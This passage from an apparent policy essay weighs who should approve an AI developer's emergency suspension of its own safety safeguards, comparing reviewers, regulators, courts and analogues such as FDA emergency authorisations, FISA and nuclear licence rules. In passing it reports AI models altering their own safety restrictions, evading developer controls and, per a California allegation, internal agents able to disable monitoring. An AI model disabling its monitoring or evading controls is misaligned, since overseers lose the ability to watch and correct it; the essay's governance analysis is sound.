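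They also acknowledge that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a laboratory could withdraw if stopping would be expensive. A developer could make a similar arrangement for suspensions harder to abandon by writing into its SB 53 framework that the reviewer must consent to any suspension, as long as amending the framework required the same consent.

### Permitting instead of stopping

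A supervisor with a stop authority can already prevent some suspensions. If a developer cut short a promised two-week test to release a powerful model, the supervisor could stop the release. But the proposal's list of actions that a supervisor could halt does not include switching off the biology screening on a model already in use. Anyone adapting the proposal would need to add the removal of a published safeguard to that list.

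The rule for what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond also has to change. An overworked supervisor with the authority to stop work lets risky work through, but an overworked reviewer whose permission is needed for a suspension keeps a hospital waiting. The contract should therefore specify what happens if the reviewer hasn't answered within the time limit. If the suspension could do irreversible harm, the request should be treated as refused.

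The steps for escalating a concern could be too slow for a request to suspend a commitment. If the named executive, the board and the independent body each took a day, the decision would take three days. In an epidemic where infections double every four days, infections would grow by 68% in that time. The request should go straight to an on-call reviewer who already knows the system and can approve the suspension, refuse it or limit it, for example to ten specific hospitals.

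The emergency stop is easier to adapt. As proposed, it lets a supervisor act alone for a short time, but only the independent body can prolong the action. The same rule could require a developer that loosens a safeguard in an urgent case to restore it after, say, 48 hours unless the outside body agrees to an extension. The developer would still control the first 48 hours, so this would be unsafe for anything that cannot be undone, such as publishing a model's weights.

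A harder problem is that nobody authorized an external reviewer to accept danger on other people's behalf. If METR approved a suspension and someone then used the unguarded model to make a weapon, the victims would have had no say in choosing METR and no way to remove it. They didn't choose the developer's executives either, but the developer had at least promised them a safeguard, and METR would have released the developer from that promise.

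Refusing a suspension requires less authority than approving one, because a refusal leaves in place a promise that the developer made voluntarily. A refusal can still lead to deaths, but a private reviewer has a better claim to enforce a developer's promise than to decide how much danger the public should bear. The reviewer can also establish facts, such as whether a smaller exemption would work, without claiming to represent anyone.

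OpenAI has conceded part of this point. It wrote in the proposal Khan examined that decisions about the pace of AI should not rest with "any one lab, company, or special interest group" and should be made through democratic processes. A nonprofit with six people in a developer's office does not meet that standard, even if those people are honest and expert.

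## Giving the decision to a regulator or another part of government

A government has a stronger claim than a private reviewer to decide how much danger the public should accept. Voters can remove the people who run it, and a legislature can set out in advance what an official must establish before letting a developer suspend a commitment. An official with legal powers can also fine a developer that suspends a commitment after being refused permission.

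A regulator can also consider several developers together. Suppose five companies screen biology questions, and in an epidemic each asks to switch the screening off for hospitals. Each can argue that its request adds little risk because the other four are about to do the same. A regulator with all five requests can see that this argument is circular. It could approve the company whose model helps doctors most and refuse the rest, which would give hospitals much of the benefit and keep four of the five screens in place.

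No US regulator has this role yet. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. An auditor might well discover that a developer had switched off a safeguard, but whether that broke the law would depend on what counts as reasonable, which Reuters could not determine.

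### Powers to stop a model

Two US House bills from July 2026 set out emergency powers in detail. They are the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, and the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, confirms that the "Secretary" who would hold the FRONTIER Act's emergency power is the Secretary of Commerce.

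| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting an under secretary |
| Required finding | A "covered incident" has already occurred | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order |
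| Length of an order | No end date | Up to 45 days if provisional, then 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Appeal to the official | Petition within 48 hours, answer within 5 days; silence counts as a refusal | Application for a hearing within 10 days, decision within 30 days |
| Appeal to a court | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order | Federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order |
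| Top civil penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

Both emergency powers only tighten safety requirements, so neither lets an official release a developer from its own safety framework. The measures in the Kill Switch Act range from slowing a model down to shutting it off, and an order under the FRONTIER Act can only suspend or restrict a model. The Secretary of Commerce must lift an order once the danger has passed, but this only returns the developer to its position before the order.

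The Kill Switch Act would also not cover a developer's decision to loosen a safeguard. One of its examples of lost control is a model that alters its "safety restrictions" without its developer's authorisation. The same alteration would not meet that definition if the chief executive authorised it, so the Secretary could not act until some other incident occurred.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could prevent some suspensions. She may base a restriction on whether a model has particular safeguards, so she could forbid a developer to offer a model without biology screening. But she would first have to determine that the unscreened model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Removing the screening for the whole public might meet that standard, but removing it for ten hospitals for two weeks probably wouldn't, in which case she couldn't use the emergency power to overrule the developer.

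The bill would at least put some suspensions on record. Auditors would have to describe any material deviation from a developer's framework and the developer's reasons for it, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the auditors' report within 30 days of receiving it. The largest developers would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the government. If that organisation found that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The organisation could therefore seek to have an unsafe suspension stopped, but could not veto it.

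A legislator who wanted to add a power to approve suspensions to one of these bills would first need to shorten its deadlines. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer that asks her to lift an order. If infections double every four days, they grow more than elevenfold in that time. The Kill Switch Act allows five days, which is better, but infections would still more than double. It also treats an unanswered request as refused. That rule would suit suspensions well, because the safeguard would stay on if an official failed to answer.

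The appeals process would also need to change. Both bills let only the developer challenge an order, which makes sense when the order hurts the developer. But a developer that gets the suspension it asked for has no reason to appeal, and the people exposed to the extra risk would have no right to. Officials would therefore face challenges for refusing too many suspensions but not for approving too many.

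### The SAFE AI outline, California's recommendations and the new Congress

The SAFE AI Act is so far only an outline. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, the sponsors promise federal safety requirements, civil penalties, a "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models, and due process for developers. The announcement does not name the official who would use the emergency authority or explain how developers could appeal, and the sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text. They mention no power to relax a requirement.

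California's recommendations, published on November 18, 2026, call for baseline standards set by the state and would allow emergency shutdowns, according to Bureau of AI's summary. Developers could not amend those standards as they can their own commitments. Unless the law allowed waivers, nobody could lawfully permit even a sensible suspension of a standard, so the law's drafters would have to decide who could grant a waiver.

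Other proposals also focus on stopping AI systems. Anthropic's draft bill would let only the Commerce Department act, and only by asking a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so.

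The November elections improved the chances of some of these measures. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists incoming Democratic majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu's bill was still in committee. Lieu wanted to pass it before the new Congress met in January, when he would join the House Democratic leadership.

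President Trump remains an obstacle. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described him on December 4 as resisting anything that could hinder the industry. The new majorities fall short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. For now, federal officials probably won't have the power to approve a developer's suspension of its commitments.

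### Permission to skip a safety requirement

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a federal bill proposed in 2025, would give developers room to test and launch AI products free of what his office called "outdated or inflexible federal rules". In Common Dreams' *Advocates Warn Against Ted Cruz's Industry-Friendly 'Sandbox' for AI*, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that companies could get "hall passes" from rules meant to protect the public. The bill is a poor model for an emergency power because it concerns government rules, not developers' own promises, and is meant to encourage new products. An applicant for an emergency waiver should have to show that people will suffer without it.

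Article 46 of the EU AI Act is a closer model. Before makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first, can put them on the market, the Act requires a conformity assessment to show that the systems meet its safety requirements. Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules in its country, can let a particular system into use before the assessment is finished, but only for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission lasts for a limited period while the maker completes the assessment.

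The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive safety requirements, but it can allow the system to be used before the full procedure is complete. It must tell the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the permission unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

An official could give the agency early access to the new model on the third day of a two-week test, on condition that the testers finish their work, and could withdraw the model if they find a serious problem. This approach fits the biology screening less well, because a developer that switches off the screen removes the protection itself, and a later assessment can't make up for the days without it.

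Article 46 also lets police and civil protection authorities use a high-risk system without prior permission in an urgent case, such as an imminent threat to someone's life, provided they request permission during or after the use without undue delay. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard the system's outputs. EU lawmakers gave this option of retrospective approval to public authorities, not to the companies that sell the systems. Discarding the outputs is a useful remedy when police have used an unapproved system to search for a suspect, but it does little if a model has already given someone dangerous instructions.

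Developers can't use Article 46 to suspend a safety framework, because it applies to high-risk systems and their assessments, while a framework contains a company's own promises about its most capable models. But Article 46's main conditions would be easy to apply to frameworks: a named authority decides, for a particular system, for an exceptional reason and a limited period, and other authorities can object.

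### Hydroxychloroquine in 2020

American medicines law includes a similar power with a longer record. An emergency use authorisation lets doctors use a medicine that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved for that purpose. The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify such authorisations. The FDA must then conclude that the disease is serious or life-threatening, that it is reasonable to believe the medicine may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.

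These conditions resemble the first three questions of the emergency test proposed earlier, which cover the harm, the remedy and less drastic measures. The standard for effectiveness is deliberately low because a new epidemic leaves no time for the trials the FDA normally expects.

On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorised the use of two related malaria drugs from the national stockpile, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for hospital patients with Covid-19 who could not join a clinical trial. The evidence at the time came largely from laboratory work and small studies, and President Trump had already promoted hydroxychloroquine in public. On April 24 the FDA warned that the drugs could cause dangerous heart rhythm problems. In early June a large British trial found that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients. The FDA revoked the authorisation on June 15 because it no longer believed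 that the drugs were likely to work or that their benefits outweighed their risks.

The outcome partly supports giving the decision to a regulator. The FDA had published its conditions, so when the evidence changed it could say which ones the drugs no longer met. It had also limited the authorisation to hospital patients, whom doctors could monitor. A company selling the drugs would have had less reason to withdraw them so quickly.

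But the FDA could reverse itself because researchers elsewhere had run a proper trial. Nobody will run one on a suspended AI safeguard unless somebody plans it, and without one the regulator may learn nothing new during the suspension. A regulator that lets hospitals use an unscreened model should therefore require the developer to keep comparing the model's answers with the screened version's, and to report the results every few days.

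The authorisation also had no fixed end date. An emergency use authorisation lasts until the FDA revokes it or the health secretary ends the underlying declaration. Article 46 is safer on this point because the permission must be temporary from the start.

The FDA was not fully independent of the applicant either. The request for authorisation came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, part of the same health department as the FDA, and the president had publicly taken a side. Rick Bright, the authority's director at the time, later alleged that political appointees had pressed for much wider access to the drug.

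### China's emergency-response system

China's Emergency Response Law, as Zhang and colleagues explain, divides an emergency into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies running AI services prepare for incidents, watch for them and act quickly.

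Under this arrangement, a public body decides in advance what kinds of event count as incidents and how serious they are, while companies do much of the practical work. A suspension procedure could divide the work the same way. A regulator would publish a list of qualifying emergencies, and a developer could suspend its commitments quickly when one occurred but could not add to the list. However, the list would omit any emergency nobody had foreseen.

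Chinese regulators can also control AI by directing the organisations that use it. When OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone could adapt, spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises. In an epidemic, an American health regulator might instead allow certain hospitals to use an unscreened model under specified supervision. The health regulator would know more about hospitals than an AI regulator.

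The four phases that Zhang and colleagues describe are for preventing and containing harm from AI, and they include no procedure for waiving a safeguard. The paper also cites research on a problem with the Chinese government's wider role, which is that it makes AI policy and regulates the industry but also invests in AI companies, supplies them and buys from them. A government with these interests may find it hard to judge a suspension that would benefit it.

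### When the government wants the safeguard lifted

American governments have some of the same interests. Critics of the Kill Switch Act worry mainly that officials will abuse the power to stop a model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that such control over an information system would be "extraordinarily dangerous" in the wrong hands. He also feared that companies would do the minimum the government required and then stop competing on safety. Official approval of suspensions could have a similar effect, because a developer with signed permission might stop asking whether the suspension was wise.

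Letting the government permit a developer to loosen its commitments carries a separate risk, because the government may be the customer that wants the looser model. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 is the clearest example. The company had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept any lawful use instead.

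The Pentagon argued that the law and the military chain of command should govern how the armed forces use what they buy, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. It also said it had no plans to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. It also argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that surveillance law did not yet account for this.

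On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first. It was uncertain whether the government could use the law to make a company change its terms for offering a model. Officials also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. Amodei refused the demand. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since they treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

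When the deadline came, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some of them six months to phase the products out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, and the Pentagon formally notified the company in early March. Anthropic sued on March 9. It filed in both a federal court in California and the federal appeals court in Washington because the government had relied on two different procurement laws.

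The first rulings favored different sides. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that Anthropic was likely to prove that officials had illegally punished it for its public stance. On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. Its judges were reluctant to interfere in how the military obtained AI during an armed conflict. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither settled how far the government may go to make a company drop a safeguard. The courts may have ruled again since then.

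The dispute was over use restrictions in Anthropic's customer terms. The Pentagon did not ask the company to suspend any test or security measure in its Responsible Scaling Policy. But a government could apply the same pressure to get a model before its testing was complete, and SB 53's exception for federal contracts could even excuse the company from following its framework.

The Pentagon's argument resembles the case for a regulator. If elected governments should decide how much risk the public bears, it seems odd to let a company overrule one. But a government department has the authority to make that decision only if a law grants it. A department that needs a product by Friday is acting as a buyer, and Congress had not passed a law telling the Pentagon to decide which safeguards AI developers should keep.

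Different parts of the government may also want opposite things. The Pentagon punished Anthropic in February and March for keeping restrictions. The Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was based on the opposite worry, that Fable's safeguards were too weak. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, which left the technology to state laws and general-purpose statutes. A developer told to get "the government's" consent could have asked whichever department was most likely to agree.

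The FRONTIER Act would partly fix this. It would make the Secretary of Commerce's emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Another department's order on that ground would be unenforceable. But the clause covers only restrictions, so it would not stop the Pentagon from pressing a company to remove a safeguard.

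A law on suspensions would need a similar rule, which could name one civilian regulator as the only body able to consent to a suspension and require every other department to apply to it in writing. The regulator could keep military secrets out of the public version of the request and send the full version to congressional committees, which under the FRONTIER Act would have to receive a copy of any emergency order within three days. A president who wanted the safeguard removed could still pressure the regulator, as Bright alleged that political appointees had done over hydroxychloroquine. But the pressure would leave a record, and officials would find it harder to present a demand as the developer's own idea.

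The developer should also remain free to keep a safeguard after the regulator consents to suspending it. An emergency use authorisation allows doctors to prescribe a medicine but does not force them to. If consent worked the same way, a developer released from its promise by the government could still keep the safeguard on if its engineers thought removing it was too dangerous. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was so serious because it might have taken that choice away.

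## Giving the decision to a court

US federal judges hold office for life, so a president or a developer has less power over them than over a regulator. Judges can examine secret documents in private and punish anyone who defies an order. But a court acts only when someone with standing (the right to sue) brings a case. The court also needs a legal duty to enforce, and a developer's voluntary promise may not create one.

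### Before, during and after a suspension

A developer that wanted a judge's permission to switch off its biology screening during an epidemic would currently have nowhere to apply. Federal courts only decide actual disputes, and no US statute lets a developer ask for release from its own safety framework. If California's Attorney General threatened to sue under SB 53, the developer could ask a court to declare the suspension lawful, but the epidemic might be over before the court ruled. If the commitment is purely voluntary, the developer has no legal duty for a judge to lift.

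A developer would need a court's permission to suspend a safeguard that the court had already ordered it to keep. California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the state won and the order required OpenAI to monitor every AI agent it tests, OpenAI could not switch the monitoring off on its own authority, even for an urgent repair. It would have to ask the court to change the order, normally by showing that the facts had materially changed, and the Attorney General could oppose the request.

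Courts are better equipped to end a suspension that has already begun. A judge can order a developer to restore a safeguard while the case continues, within hours if the case is urgent. State attorneys general are the most likely to seek such an order, because they sue on the public's behalf and don't have to show that the suspension injured them. The Florida Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI, for example, relies on the office's authority to act in the public interest to enforce the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices.

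In September 2026 Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*. Eight other states have sued in their own courts. According to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, they want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. Asking a judge to restore one promised safeguard is a far smaller request than either of these.

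People who have only been exposed to more danger would struggle to sue. Federal courts require an injury that has happened or is imminent, and a private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property. A customer whose contract promised the safeguard could sue for breach, but the people a released pathogen might infect have no contract with the developer.

Someone hurt by a suspension can sue, and a voluntary promise may then expose the developer to liability it didn't intend to take on. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for "negligent undertaking". Under this doctrine, someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for physical harm if their carelessness increases the danger or if the harm occurs because people relied on them. A developer that carelessly dropped its biology screening could face such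 a claim. But the plaintiff would have to prove that dropping the screening caused the injury, which would be difficult if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

Public officials have other ways to hold a developer to a voluntary promise. They can argue that the promise misled people, as California does in its suit against OpenAI. They can also use charity law against OpenAI, because its parent is a nonprofit foundation. In a letter published by MLex (2025), the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required safe deployment, and that they would enforce this. But a developer may not have broken any law if it has no charitable parent, openly announces that it is suspending a purely voluntary promise, and hurts nobody.

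### Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act

The clearest current proposal to give a judge a role in an AI emergency is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico revealed on October 16, 2026. One of its three provisional titles is the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation, Governance, and Incident Safety (AEGIS) Act. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page text with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank.

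Under the draft bill, independent evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. If the Secretary of Commerce approved in writing, the department could ask the federal district court in Washington to halt the model. The judge could suspend it for an initial 45 days, and the order could cover development and internal use as well as release.

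The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk that meets SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model.

The 72-hour limit is less strict than it sounds, because it starts only when the evaluator completes the assessment. An evaluator who took three weeks to confirm a suspected danger would still be on time.

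Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the judge's role in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He wanted courts to act as quickly in these cases as they can on urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and he accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power.

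Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. When the Commerce Department restricted its models in June, the company cooperated instead of going to court (HSF Kramer, 2026), so no judge tested the government's evidence. The AEGIS procedure would require a judge to do so before a model went offline. But Cimino said the bill would not replace export controls, which the government used in June, so it might not have helped Anthropic then.

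Nathan Calvin of Encode called the bar for a court order "absurdly high" in comments that Mowshowitz collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Under the draft bill, Commerce would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not defer to its explanation. The judge would also have to consider how a stop would harm the developer and others, but Calvin says the draft lists no considerations in favor of a stop. He read another provision as barring states from suspending models to protect their own citizens. He thinks the bill would leave people less protected than they are now.

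Anthropic partly conceded on state law, telling lawmakers that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino promised only further discussion of the standard of proof.

Cimino's comparison with workplace safety supports his critics. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a judge can restrain an imminent danger before hearing from the employer, although an order made without notice lasts no more than five days. Mowshowitz argues that dangerous models need the same treatment and should be taken offline before the case is argued. He seems right about orders to stop a model, because a developer can usually recover from five lost days.

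### Reversing the AEGIS procedure

The AEGIS draft is about stopping models and gives nobody the power to release a developer from a safety commitment. But some of what Calvin dislikes would be useful in a rule on suspensions. A demanding standard of proof makes it hard to change the status quo. That keeps a possibly dangerous model running when Commerce wants to stop it, but it would also keep a safeguard in place when a developer wants to suspend it.

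The table shows how Congress could reverse each step. The right-hand column is a construction, not an existing proposal.

| | AEGIS draft: stopping a model | Reversed: suspending a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Commerce Department, with the secretary's written approval | Developer, with the chief executive's written approval |
| Outside evidence | Evaluator reports a danger within 72 hours of completing an assessment | Evaluator reports within hours on whether the safeguard blocks urgent help |
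| What the applicant must show | The model poses an imminent catastrophic risk that no alternative would prevent | The suspension would prevent serious, imminent harm that no narrower one would prevent |
| Harm on the other side | Harm to the developer and others from losing the model | Harm to the public from losing the safeguard |
| First order lasts | 45 days | A few days |
| Other federal bodies | May not suspend a model | May not authorise a suspension |

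The judge should compare the harm a suspension would prevent with the harm it might cause, and require a stronger justification for a wider exemption. If the thresholds were simply reversed, so that a suspension had to prevent more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, the judge would have to refuse a two-week exemption for ten hospitals that would probably save eight patients and add very little danger.

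Congress would also have to make the commitment legally binding, since otherwise the developer could suspend it without going to court. Like any rule on suspensions, the procedure would have to cover amendments that loosen a safeguard as well.

Someone would need to oppose the application. In an AEGIS case, the developer has reason to contest the government's evidence. In the reversed case, the people at risk wouldn't know about the hearing, so the law should give that role to Commerce or to a court-appointed lawyer representing the public. Whoever opposes the application should be able to appeal if the judge grants it.

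### Acting first and asking a judge afterwards

Some emergencies leave no time even for a short hearing. Article 5(3) of the EU AI Act addresses this problem for police use of real-time biometric identification, such as cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a watchlist. The Act bans police from using these systems in public places except for a few purposes, including finding abduction victims and preventing an imminent threat to life. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions.

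Police must normally first get permission from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. In a justified case of urgency, they may start without permission if they request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs.

The authority may approve the use only if it has "objective evidence or clear indications" that the use is necessary and proportionate. It must limit the permission to the time, area and people strictly necessary. It must also consider both the harm that could follow if police did not use the system and the consequences of using it for the rights of everyone concerned. Calvin found that the AEGIS draft lacked this two-sided comparison.

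Article 5(3) sets a deadline for the request but not for the judge's decision. Unless national law sets one, police who apply on time could continue for as long as the judge takes to decide. Under a similar rule, a developer that had switched off a safeguard would have little reason to press for a quick decision.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act closes this gap. It normally requires the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States. In an emergency, the Attorney General may authorise the surveillance if there is no time to get an order and the facts would justify one. The Attorney General must inform a judge when authorising it and apply for an order as soon as practicable and within seven days.

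Without an order, the surveillance must end when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses the application, or after seven days, whichever comes first. The government then generally can't use the collected information as evidence. It also can't use or disclose information about Americans without their consent, unless the Attorney General approves because the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

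Telling a judge at the start would suit AI suspensions well, because a developer could not later claim that it suspended the safeguard on a different day or for a different reason. But the seven-day limit was only 24 hours when Congress set it in 1978, and Congress raised it to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. Developers would probably also ask for more time once they had a short deadline.

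If the judge refuses, both laws try to take away what the applicant gained. A court could do the same for some suspensions of AI safety commitments. If a developer had suspended a limit on using a new model for AI research, the judge could order it to delete whatever the research produced. If it had released a product early, the judge could order it to give up the revenue.

### Arguments against leaving it to judges

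Most judges know little about AI, but they already decide technical disputes over patents and medicines, and they can appoint their own experts. A judge could follow evidence that a biology screen had blocked 40 urgent hospital requests. Predicting what attackers would do without the screen is much harder, and experts may disagree. Judges also need help to find out whether a developer is obeying their orders. The Associated Press reports that, according to California, OpenAI had found that its internal agents could disable monitoring. A court that ordered a developer to keep monitoring on would need someone with access to check that it stayed on.

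A judge can act on secret evidence, but obtaining it may take time. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A developer asking for a suspension would have more reason to produce its records quickly, since the judge could refuse the request until it did. But it could still leave out records that hurt its case.

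A court that hears from only one side can miss serious errors. The U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually hears only from the government. From 1979 to 2012 it refused about a dozen of some 34,000 applications, though its defenders point out that officials often change or withdraw weak applications before a formal refusal. The court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, and in 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General found 17 significant errors or omissions in them. These were ordinary applications, and an emergency would leave even less time for checking.

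Since 2015 the surveillance court has been able to call on outside lawyers and technical experts in cases that raise new or significant questions. For AI suspensions, someone should argue against the suspension in every case, because there would probably be far fewer cases and a mistake could affect many more people.

Judges may also accept a claim of emergency too readily when the government makes it. In August, a California judge found that one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was retaliation and not a response to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But in late September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A developer acting alone would get no such deference,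 though it might get some if the Pentagon supported its request.

A court that rules after a suspension can fine the developer, order compensation for victims and perhaps deter other companies. But if the suspension could do irreversible harm, a court can protect the public only by deciding beforehand whether to allow it. A developer that can't wait for a hearing should therefore have to keep the safeguard on.

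## Dividing the decision and attaching safeguards

Each of the four possible deciders is good at only part of the job. A developer can respond to its engineers at any hour, but it benefits from approving a suspension. A court is independent, but it will rarely hear a case before the emergency is over. Because a suspension involves several decisions made at different times, those decisions can be divided among different people.

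The developer should be the one to claim that an emergency exists, because its staff hold the evidence. It can also approve the first hours without the safeguard, provided it can restore the safeguard without lasting harm. An external reviewer should then decide whether the safeguard stays off for several more days. A suspension lasting weeks should require approval from a public authority, because the public bears the risk. Whoever judges the episode afterwards should have made none of these decisions, because anyone who approved a suspension has a reason to find it justified.

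Dividing the decision could leave the claim untested, because the reviewer may assume that the developer has tested it, and the authority may assume that the reviewer has. The reviewer and the authority should therefore each look at the original logs and write their own reasons. If the authority's approval repeats whole sentences from the developer's request, the authority probably didn't check much.

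### Acting first in a reactor or a cockpit

Since 1983, the US Code of Federal Regulations has allowed nuclear plants to depart from the safety rules in their licences in an emergency. A plant may do so only when it must act immediately to protect public health and safety and cannot immediately see a way to protect people adequately or equally well while following its licence. At a working reactor, a licensed senior operator or someone more senior must approve the departure before anyone acts.

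The plant doesn't have to persuade an outsider first, but it must report quickly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* gives it one hour to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, that it has departed from its technical specifications, the detailed operating limits in its licence. While the event continues, it must also report whether its protective measures are working and any plant behaviour that staff don't understand. A written report is due within 60 days. Newer rules for commercial reactors, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, use the same test for departing from a licence.

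An AI developer could adopt the test almost word for word. Like the five-question test proposed earlier, it would rule out suspending a commitment only to keep up with a competitor, or when an equally protective substitute was readily available.

Under draft guidance in the NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the decision to depart from a licence requirement passes to more senior staff if they are available, who don't need an operator's licence or the agreement of anyone who has one. An earlier industry template for nuclear plants' security plans required both the emergency director and a licensed operator to agree. AI developers should follow the template rather than this guidance, because a chief executive has more commercial reason to approve a suspension than the engineer who runs the safeguard, and getting a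 second signature takes minutes.

Nuclear law also keeps military needs separate from public safety. A plant may depart from its licence for national security only in an emergency established by an act of Congress or a presidential order. The departure must serve objectives that the national command authority has designated through the NRC, so a defence official can't authorise it by contacting the plant directly. A similar rule for AI would stop a government customer from presenting its own demand as a public health emergency.

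A reactor's instruments can show operators within minutes whether an action is working, but an AI developer that switches off its biology screening may never learn that someone obtained dangerous advice. The developer should therefore have a narrower power to act first than a nuclear operator has, limited to steps it can reverse.

Pilots have more freedom. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* lets a pilot facing an in-flight emergency break any of the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot has to send a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. A pilot who departs from an air traffic clearance must also tell controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

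Such light reporting is reasonable in aviation. Controllers can often see that a plane has left its course, the flight will end within hours, and a pilot who judges badly may die. When an AI developer suspends a safeguard, outsiders can't see that it is off, the suspension can continue for months, and the executive who decided on it doesn't face the same personal danger. The limit on how far a pilot may deviate is worth copying, but not the reporting rule.

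### Two approvals at the Federal Reserve

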